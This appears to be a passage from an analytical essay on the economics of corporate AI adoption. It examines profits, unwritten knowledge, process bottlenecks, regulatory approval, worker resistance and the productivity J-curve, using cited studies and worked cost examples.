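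OpenAI's customer data show faster growth among companies that have already adopted AI. According to *How Organizations Use AI*, by researchers who work for OpenAI or were paid by it, the amount of text that ChatGPT Enterprise produced grew sevenfold from June 2025 to March 2026. It grew almost fourfold among organisations that already had the product in June 2025, so they account for about half of the increase. Coding agents still produced little of the text, so nearly all of the increase came from ordinary chatbot use.

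The listed American companies that bought the product were larger and more valuable than those that didn't, and they spent more on research and development, and on sales and administration, relative to their size. The researchers see this as a sign that companies need earlier investments in knowledge and organisation to make use of AI. That is plausible, but a company that spends heavily on administration also has more people who write reports and emails all day, which could be why it bought the product. The study can't show what share of companies has adopted AI, because the comparison group may include companies that use a competitor's product, and because OpenAI released data on only a random sample of its listed customers to protect commercial information.

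The growth at existing customers suggests that firms take many months to find the uses of AI that are worth its price, even after they have paid for it. But seven times as much text doesn't mean seven times as much value, since a longer report may be no more useful than a short one.

### Effects on profits

Firms could use AI for only a few tasks and still profit if they chose the right ones. Yu and colleagues looked for such gains in company accounts. Among technology companies, the average net profit margin was 14.4 percent at the lowest level of AI adoption, 12.4 percent at level 3 and 17.4 percent at level 5. The researchers call this a J-curve, in which profits dip while a company adjusts to a technology and rise once it has learned to use it.

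These are mostly comparisons between different companies, and the more profitable ones may just have more money to spend on AI. The technology companies at level 5 also include several that sell AI or the equipment for it, such as Nvidia and Microsoft, so their margins don't show what an insurer would gain by using it. Outside technology, companies at level 4 had higher margins than those at level 3, but the study has too few at level 5 for a meaningful comparison. The study found no clear link between AI adoption and revenue per employee, its measure of productivity.

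Other studies have similar problems with cause and effect. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that firms which use AI more broadly also report better business performance, but well-run firms may both perform better and adopt more AI. A 2026 paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, summarised by TechInformed, compared firms' reasons for using AI in 2016–2018 with later outcomes in their industries. Productivity grew faster in industries where firms had been relatively keen to use AI to expand their range of goods and services. Labour's contribution to output did not fall significantly in industries where firms had mainly wanted to automate labour. The study covers older kinds of AI, but it suggests that the largest gains may not come from doing existing paperwork more cheaply.

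In McKinsey's August 2026 survey, 37 percent of companies reported that AI had affected their operating profit at all, a share that had not grown. Respondents may credit AI with gains that came from elsewhere, and the figure includes very small effects. Even so, well over half of the companies reported no effect, including many with far larger budgets than the average firm in the Census survey.

Slok's statement in October that companies outside technology had seen "zero financial payoff" and managers' reports to McKinsey that AI had raised profits can both be true. Suppose a wholesaler with $100 million in sales processes 50,000 invoices a year with the connected system from the earlier example. It saves $100,000 and pays $60,000 in fixed costs, which leaves $40,000. Its manager could truthfully tell McKinsey that AI had raised profits, but the gain is only 0.04 percent of sales. An analyst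 reading its accounts couldn't distinguish that gain from the effect of an ordinary change in fuel prices or demand. If inference were free, the gain would rise to $50,000, which would still be too small for the analyst to detect.

Profits can also understate the value of AI. If all wholesalers save the same amount and compete on price, their customers receive most of the benefit. Firms record training and integration as expenses immediately, while the savings may take years to arrive. Weak profits therefore don't show that AI is useless in conventional industries. These objections are weaker against the more modest reading of Slok's claim, that the gains so far are small, because the Census figures show that most of these firms use AI for little of their work.

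## Obstacles inside firms and in regulation

A model can do a task well, for less than the task is worth, and still add little value to a firm. It may lack information that only two or three employees have. The step it speeds up may belong to a process that is slow for other reasons. A security officer, a court or a professional body may not allow its use, and staff and managers may prefer things as they are. People who think organisation is the limit usually mean some mixture of these obstacles, but cheaper inference would help with some much more than others.

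### Knowledge that nobody has written down

An agent repairing a program can usually read the whole program. To plan how to sell more to a wholesaler's largest customer, however, an agent needs both the sales records and what the account manager remembers, such as a discount agreed over lunch.

Appel and colleagues looked for signs of this problem in a sample of API requests by comparing, for each type of task, how much text customers sent to Claude with how much Claude wrote. Across tasks, 1 percent more input was associated with only 0.38 percent more output, so twice as much input was associated with about 30 percent more output (2^0.38 ≈ 1.3). The researchers use output length as a rough measure of a task's complexity. Customers pay for every token, so they have a reason to send no more than the task needs. This suggests that complex work needs disproportionately more background information,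 and that a firm whose information is scattered may have more trouble supplying it than finding a capable model.

The 0.38 has other possible explanations. Appel and colleagues mention that some models perform worse as their input gets longer. Some requests also come from the middle of a session, so their input includes everything before them. Summarising a contract takes a long input and a short output, however difficult the contract is. The sample also can't show how many firms gave up because they couldn't assemble the information, since it includes only requests that customers sent.

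In *The AI revolution is running ahead of the workplace*, Rinehart (2026) describes business surveys in which managers consistently blamed slow AI adoption on fragmented, low-quality data and on IT systems that don't share information. Rinehart advises reading these surveys somewhat skeptically.

The price of inference matters here, but usually less than the cost of labor. Suppose an insurer wants an agent to follow its unwritten rules for unusual claims. Experienced staff spend 400 hours at $50 an hour writing them down, which costs $20,000, or $2.00 a claim over 10,000 claims. The resulting 60,000-word manual costs 24 cents to send to Claude Sonnet 5 at its July price, a minor expense if the agent needs it only once per claim. If the agent resends the manual at each of 50 steps, the tokens cost $12.00 a claim, or about $1.20 if the vendor's cache holds nearly all of the text. Cheaper tokens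 would make such an agent more affordable, but the insurer would still have to get the manual written first.

### Slow steps around a fast one

Suppose an insurance claim takes 20 working days from the first phone call to the payment, and reading the documents accounts for two of them. If AI makes the reading instant, the claim still takes 18 days. In general, if a process takes T days and AI removes a step of s days, the process becomes faster by a factor of

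T / (T − s)

Here that is 20/18, or about 1.11. A better or cheaper model can't improve on this, because the other 18 days go to things like waiting for a repair estimate or a police report.

The insurer's savings in wages depend on how much work a step contains, not how long it takes. A two-day step may contain only 40 minutes of work, with the file sitting in a queue the rest of the time. At $30 an hour, removing that work saves $20 a claim, which is well worth it even if the customer hardly notices the difference. If the step contains almost no work, AI saves the insurer almost nothing in wages.

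Adding capacity at one step can also move the bottleneck to another. Suppose an insurer's staff can read the documents for 100 claims a day and its adjusters can decide 110. If AI raises reading capacity to 1,000, the department can still complete only 110 claims a day. To complete more, the insurer has to retrain some readers as adjusters or let the model decide small claims without an adjuster.

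Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give a similar example from medicine in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. The researchers complain that people who point this out tend not to ask whether drug testing itself could be faster. An insurer could ask the same about its 18 days. Ordering the repair estimate on the first day instead of the sixth might save more time than AI does.

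### Getting permission

A firm that wants to connect a model to its records usually has to choose a vendor, check where the data will go, and agree on a contract that settles who pays for mistakes. This work takes time and adds to the fixed cost of adoption. In the earlier example, a wholesaler with 50,000 invoices a year gains $40,000 a year from its connected system, so a nine-month review costs it $30,000 in lost savings. Halving the price of inference would save the firm $5,000 a year, so it would take six years to make up for the delay.

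The experience of American public defenders, who represent people too poor to hire a lawyer, shows what permission involves in practice. They badly need help, since some in Louisiana have had caseloads as high as 1,000 clients. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (Cheong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 16 current or former public defenders and one investigator, which continued until March 2026. All but one were eager to use AI to get through the evidence in their cases. One described receiving 12 hours of video from prosecutors, about ten of which had nothing to do with the crime. Yet 59 percent of the participants had never used AI at work.

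The interviews pointed to four barriers:

- **Cost.** A defender in a public office said that new technology needs testing and vetting, and that the county has to approve the money. A private lawyer who takes public defence cases couldn't afford a subscription to Westlaw, a standard legal database.
- **Office policy.** Some offices allow only the AI tools built into Westlaw and its competitor Lexis. Others have no formal rules, only general warnings.
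- **Confidentiality.** This was the foremost concern for everyone. Prosecutors sometimes hand over bank records or the names of informants on condition that the material never leaves the office or enters an AI system. Under such an agreement, a defender can't even have a recording transcribed by AI.
- **Quality.** Nine participants found the results unhelpful or unreliable. One said that the tools often cite real cases that don't support the point they are supposed to prove.

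Token prices play almost no part in any of these obstacles. Claude Fable 5.2 could read a transcript of 12 hours of continuous talk for a little over a dollar. When defenders cite cost, they mean the price of a subscription and the effort of getting a county to approve it. Cheaper tokens might eventually lower the subscription price, but they wouldn't speed up the county's approval or change what a defender has promised a prosecutor.

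The sample is small, and many of the people the researchers contacted didn't reply, so the interviews can't show how common each barrier is. Private lawyers who take these cases part-time are a useful comparison because they don't have an office policy to follow. One of them asked ChatGPT for a section of the state's law. The first answer was wrong, but the lawyer found the right section fairly quickly by "working it and babysitting it". Without a bureaucracy, this lawyer used AI more freely, but still had to check the answers and had very little money.

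Unclear rules may be more common than strict ones. *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (Verì, 2026) reports on interviews at one software company, where 41 of 65 employees knew of no AI policy and another 18 were unsure what it said. Even so, 36 of the 65 used AI often, including 31 who didn't know the rules. Some employees were unsure whether they could use AI with sensitive information. Unclear rules may therefore do little to stop employees from using AI to draft emails, but do much more to stop them from using it on customers' files. Much of the routine work in insurance and health care involves such files. The employees were volunteers at a single technology company, so the share who didn't know the rules could be very different elsewhere.

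### Licences, liability and why approval exists

Where the law or a professional body requires a qualified person to approve each result, the cost per result can't fall below the cost of that person's time. Suppose a model drafts decisions on small insurance claims for 5 cents each, and a licensed adjuster paid $60 an hour must spend three minutes on every draft. Each decision costs $3.05. If the model cost nothing to run, that would fall to $3.00. If the regulator let the adjuster review only one draft in ten, the average cost would fall to 35 cents.

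Lawyers already work under rules of this kind. Cheong and colleagues cite an opinion of the American Bar Association, the profession's main national body, that lawyers must verify what an AI tool produces. American judges have issued more than 100 orders on the subject. Some ban AI-written filings, and others require lawyers to disclose them. One defender called the disclosure orders vague and unenforceable because nobody can agree whether a spelling correction counts as generative AI. A cautious firm under such an order may avoid AI even where the judge would have allowed it.

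The judges' orders respond to invented citations. By April 2026, one tracker had counted 1,345 incidents in which courts identified them, involving 509 lawyers and 803 people who represented themselves. Each incident takes up the court's and the other side's time, and the person who saved time by not checking bears only part of that burden. A rule that makes lawyers check shifts some of it back to them.

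Health care offers a stronger argument for careful approval. *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It was made by Epic, whose software many American hospitals use for patient records. The tool seemed accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting infections that doctors had already noticed. A hospital that ran its own trial before relying on the tool would have lost some months but avoided a dangerous mistake. The tool was a much simpler kind of AI than today's language models, but vendors' tests of those models can be misleading too.

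Few firms outside the licensed professions seem to regard regulation as their main problem. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a 2021 survey of American factories, only about 1 percent of plant managers named uncertainty about regulations or industry standards as a barrier to AI. But most of these plants used no AI, and firms tend to discover the rules only when they are close to launching something. The figure would probably be much higher among hospitals or law firms.

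### Staff and managers who would rather not

An employee who helps introduce AI often bears the trouble while the firm gets the benefit. A clerk who saves an hour a day may be given another hour of work, or lose the job. The clerk is also probably the one who knows the unwritten rules for unusual claims. Appel and colleagues suggest that workers with this kind of knowledge could become more valuable as AI spreads, which would give them a good reason not to write all of it down.

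Two surveys from April 2026 suggest that workers' resistance to AI is widespread. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman economist offers a reality check on AI adoption*, reports on a survey by Writer and the research firm Workplace Intelligence in which 29 percent of 2,400 office workers admitted to sabotaging their company's AI strategy. Of those, 30 percent, or about 9 percent of all the office workers, said they didn't want AI to take their job. In the same survey, 69 percent of executives said their companies were already making AI-related layoffs. The other survey, by the software company WalkMe, found that more than 54 percent of workers had avoided their company's AI tools and done the work by hand at least once in the previous 30 days.

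These percentages probably overstate the problem. Writer sells AI to companies, and WalkMe sells software that helps employees use other software, so both benefit if employers think their staff need help or persuasion. WalkMe's figure also includes people who sensibly do a task by hand because the AI got it wrong last time, along with people who are just stubborn. Only 9 percent of the plant managers in the 2021 survey named employees' attitudes as a barrier, though managers may not know what their staff avoid, and industrial AI was less of a threat to office jobs than language models are.

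Pressure to use AI creates its own problems. Semafor's *AI spending likely higher than suggested, analysts say* cites a report that Amazon employees were giving the company's agent unnecessary tasks to improve their usage scores. Lichtenberg describes Harvard Business School research on "symbolic adoption," in which employees appear to comply but quietly undermine the technology. A firm that measures adoption by counting logins or tokens could record very high adoption without saving any money.

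Managers' own incentives can also be an obstacle. Goldman Sachs' *Will the corporate investment in AI pay off* describes the "immense pressure" on executives to show that they have a strong AI story. That pressure favours projects that look good in a presentation over more routine ones, such as matching invoices. A department head whose budget and standing depend on the number of staff may also be unenthusiastic about a system that would halve it. I know of no good measurement of how often this happens, and managers' ambitions are much harder to survey than employees' fears.

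### The productivity J-curve

A firm has to make complementary investments to overcome these obstacles, and its output often falls during the change before rising later (a J-curve).

Suppose a claims department spends 10 percent of its staff time reorganising in the first year, 5 percent in the second and none after that. AI saves 3 percent of staff time in the first year, 6 percent in the second and 9 percent from the third year on. The department loses a net 7 percent of staff time in the first year, then gains 1 percent in the second and 9 percent in the third, when it recovers its losses. A manager who looked only at the first year would cancel the project.

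Part of the dip can be an accounting effect, because firms usually record the cost of reorganising as an immediate expense. Semafor reports that economists at Goldman Sachs think this practice is now hiding some of AI's gains.

McElheran and colleagues argue that the dip is also real. They studied American factories with Census data from before language models were common, when industrial AI mostly meant things like machine vision and software that predicts when equipment will fail. They estimated the loss in three ways:

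| Comparison | Productivity loss with one standard deviation more AI |
|---|---|
| Similar plants in 2021 | 1.33% |
| The same firms in 2012 and 2017 | about 2% |
| Plants that adopted AI only because they had the expertise | about 44% |

Well-run plants may be both more productive and more likely to use AI, which would hide a loss in a simple comparison. To get the 44 percent figure, the researchers therefore used managers' answers about whether a lack of AI expertise was holding their plant back. Having the expertise makes a plant more likely to adopt AI, and the method assumes that it doesn't affect productivity in any other way. The researchers tested this assumption in several ways, but nobody can fully prove it. The estimate also applies only to marginal adopters, about 3 percent of the plants, which were less digitised than average and may have had poor data to train a system on. The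 44 percent figure is best taken as a sign of how badly adoption can go at a plant that isn't ready. The two smaller figures are a better guide to the typical loss.

As part of the disruption, plants that adopted AI accumulated more half-finished goods, bought more robots and reduced their workforce. Plants at least 25 years old suffered most, and many of them dropped management practices that had worked well, such as reviewing performance figures with front-line workers and making sure everyone knew the production targets. McElheran and colleagues estimate that dropping these practices accounts for about half of the older plants' loss. Their estimate uses results from the trial at the Indian textile mills, where consultants introduced similar practices.

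The later gains were modest. From 2017 to 2021, greater use of AI was associated with employment growth of 0.8 percent, while employment in manufacturing as a whole fell by 1.5 percent. Among younger plants, an increase of one standard deviation in AI use was associated with about 2 percent more growth in labour productivity. These comparisons include only firms that survived until 2021, and the data don't show whether or when the average adopter recovered its losses.

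A firm that lets its staff draft letters with a chatbot should expect a much smaller dip than a factory that rebuilds a production line, but also smaller gains. Rinehart describes a study of employees at the National Bank of Slovakia, which estimated that moving them to the tasks where AI helps most would raise total output by more than 7 percent. That figure comes from a simulation, and actually moving people costs money and reduces goodwill. Most firms haven't tried anything like this. In the Census survey, about half of the firms that used AI said it had not taken over, supported or added any task for their employees, so they had little reason to reorganise.

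### How long computers took

According to Lichtenberg, Elsie Peng, an economist at Goldman Sachs, estimated how long the dip might last by comparing industries after the personal computer went on sale in 1981. Investment in computing slightly reduced productivity growth for the first four years. The gains became statistically significant only after eight years, and they peaked in the twelfth year at about 0.6 percentage points. If the launch of ChatGPT in 2022 corresponds to 1981, the gains from AI would become visible around 2030 and peak around 2034.

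Peng attributes most of the delay to reorganisation. Each dollar of computing hardware needed at least $1.70 of other investment, in software, data systems and new ways of working, and spending on reorganisation didn't rise sharply until the mid-1990s. The industries that spent most on redesigning their work gained the most, and they were not the earliest adopters.

The precedent also partly supports the view that cost is the limit. Peng names two further causes of the delay. Semiconductors and telecommunications equipment stayed expensive until competition increased in the 1990s, and uses like the internet became valuable only once many people had joined. Equipment became cheaper and firms reorganised in the same decade, so it is hard to say how much each change contributed. Firms may have put off reorganising partly because computers were still too expensive to put on every desk.

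By this standard, firms may now be spending too little on reorganisation. Lichtenberg cites a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta that implies about $280 billion of AI-related spending on reorganisation in 2026. Semafor puts spending on data centres and other infrastructure at about $700 billion, so firms would be spending roughly 40 cents on reorganisation for each dollar of infrastructure, rather than $1.70. But in the 1980s an insurer bought its own computers, whereas today a few technology companies buy most of the AI hardware, partly to train models and serve consumers. The $1.70 ratio is therefore a poor guide to what an insurer should spend on reorganisation for each dollar of tokens.

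### Whether people set the pace

Kapoor and colleagues believe that these obstacles will decide how fast AI changes society. They expect models to keep improving quickly, but they think the "speed of human and organizational change" will limit the effects more than the models' capabilities will. They criticise some of the obstacles, such as bans on legal advice from AI, and want institutions to reform so that society benefits sooner. Their article, which announces a new research organisation founded on this view, argues from examples and doesn't measure how much each obstacle matters.

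Rinehart takes a similar position and compares AI to the tractor, which spread through America's Wheat Belt in the late 1910s but took another two decades to reach the Corn Belt. Corn farmers had to reorganise their farms, but Rinehart also says that tractors reached them because of the Farmall, a model that was affordable and versatile enough for their work. The comparison therefore also supports the view that cost and capability delay adoption.

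The main counterargument is that a good enough AI would remove the obstacles itself. *AI is not a normal technology*, by the blogger theahura (2026), says there is no reason AI can't learn every task a person can do, including managing other AIs. Developers could pay people to record themselves doing a task and train AI on the recordings. Integration is also a task AI could learn. An agent that can operate ordinary programs through the screen doesn't need a special connection to the accounting software, and one that can read a firm's old emails could work out many of its unwritten rules. Reading a million 150-word emails with Fable 5.2 would cost about $1,600, far less than the $20,000 the insurer spent on its manual.

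This argument is strong for the technical part of integration, where better models could lower the fixed costs that keep small firms out. It is weaker for the rest, partly because an agent can't learn about an agreement made over lunch by reading emails. An agent that can read everybody's correspondence also needs more permission than one that reads invoices, so the security review may take longer. Redesigning a department is open-ended work, and Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between what AI can do on such work and on tasks with checkable answers. In their first test, expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers that leading agents had written. Even if an agent could plan the whole reorganisation, someone with authority would still have to carry it out.

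New firms might avoid much of the difficulty because they have no old process to protect. A new insurer could design its claims department around agents from the start and take customers from competitors that can't change. The factory data fit this idea, since McElheran and colleagues found that older firms lost more productivity than younger ones, and their estimates imply that the youngest firms gained. Firms that aimed to grow through new products and markets also lost less.

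But a new insurer still needs a licence, capital and customers, and it has no past claims on which to test its AI agents. A new law firm has to follow the same court orders as an old one. New entrants' advantage should therefore be greatest in lightly regulated work such as bookkeeping, translation or online retail. Public administration has no new entrants, so existing organisations will have to change themselves.

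### What cheaper inference would ease

Appel and colleagues point out that a single missing requirement can keep a firm from using AI for a task, however good everything else is. Suppose the price of inference is low enough for 98 percent of a firm's tasks. The model is good enough for 80 percent, the necessary information is available for 80 percent, and the firm has permission for 80 percent. If these requirements are independent of one another, AI is usable for

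0.98 × 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.80 ≈ 50 percent

of the tasks. Free inference would raise the share to 51 percent, whereas getting permission for everything would raise it to 63 percent. The figures are invented, but they show why a price cut may achieve little even when every firm says it would like one.

A firm can pay to remove some of the obstacles in this section but not others. The ones it can pay to remove count as costs in the broad sense defined in the first section.

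| Obstacle | What would remove it | Cost in the broad sense? | Effect of cheaper inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwritten knowledge | Staff time to record it | Yes | Makes long prompts cheaper |
| Slow neighbouring steps | A redesigned process | Partly | Almost none |
| Procurement and security review | Staff time, tests and a decision | Partly | Makes tests cheaper |
| Required sign-off by a professional | A change in the rule | No | Almost none |
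| Resistance | Consent, job guarantees, better targets | Partly | None, or worse if staff expect more layoffs |
| Lost output during reorganisation | Money to cover the dip | Yes | Very little |

In the survey of factories, about 43 percent of plant managers named cost as a barrier to AI, compared with 28 percent who couldn't identify a use. These figures give the narrow claim less support than they appear to, because the managers were answering about industrial AI in 2021, which had high fixed costs, and not about language models bought by the token.

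Most firms spend so little on AI that its price can hardly matter to them. Open Magazine's *The $1 Trillion AI Bet* puts the median company's AI spending at $12 per employee a month in July 2026, up from $5 at the start of the year. Halving the price would save $6 per employee a month, about the cost of 12 minutes of a clerk's time. The top tenth of spenders paid $650 per employee, so a price cut would save them much more.

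Cheaper inference could also make it easier for some firms to approve the use of AI. Before an insurer lets an agent prepare case files, its managers may want to see the agent redo 5,000 old ones. At $4 an attempt, as in the first section, the trial costs $20,000 in tokens, plus $5,000 for someone to check the results. Halving the token price would save $10,000 and might persuade a reluctant manager to run the trial. The same trial on invoices would cost only $1,000 in tokens, so a firm that hasn't tested AI on its invoices is unlikely to be waiting for a lower price.
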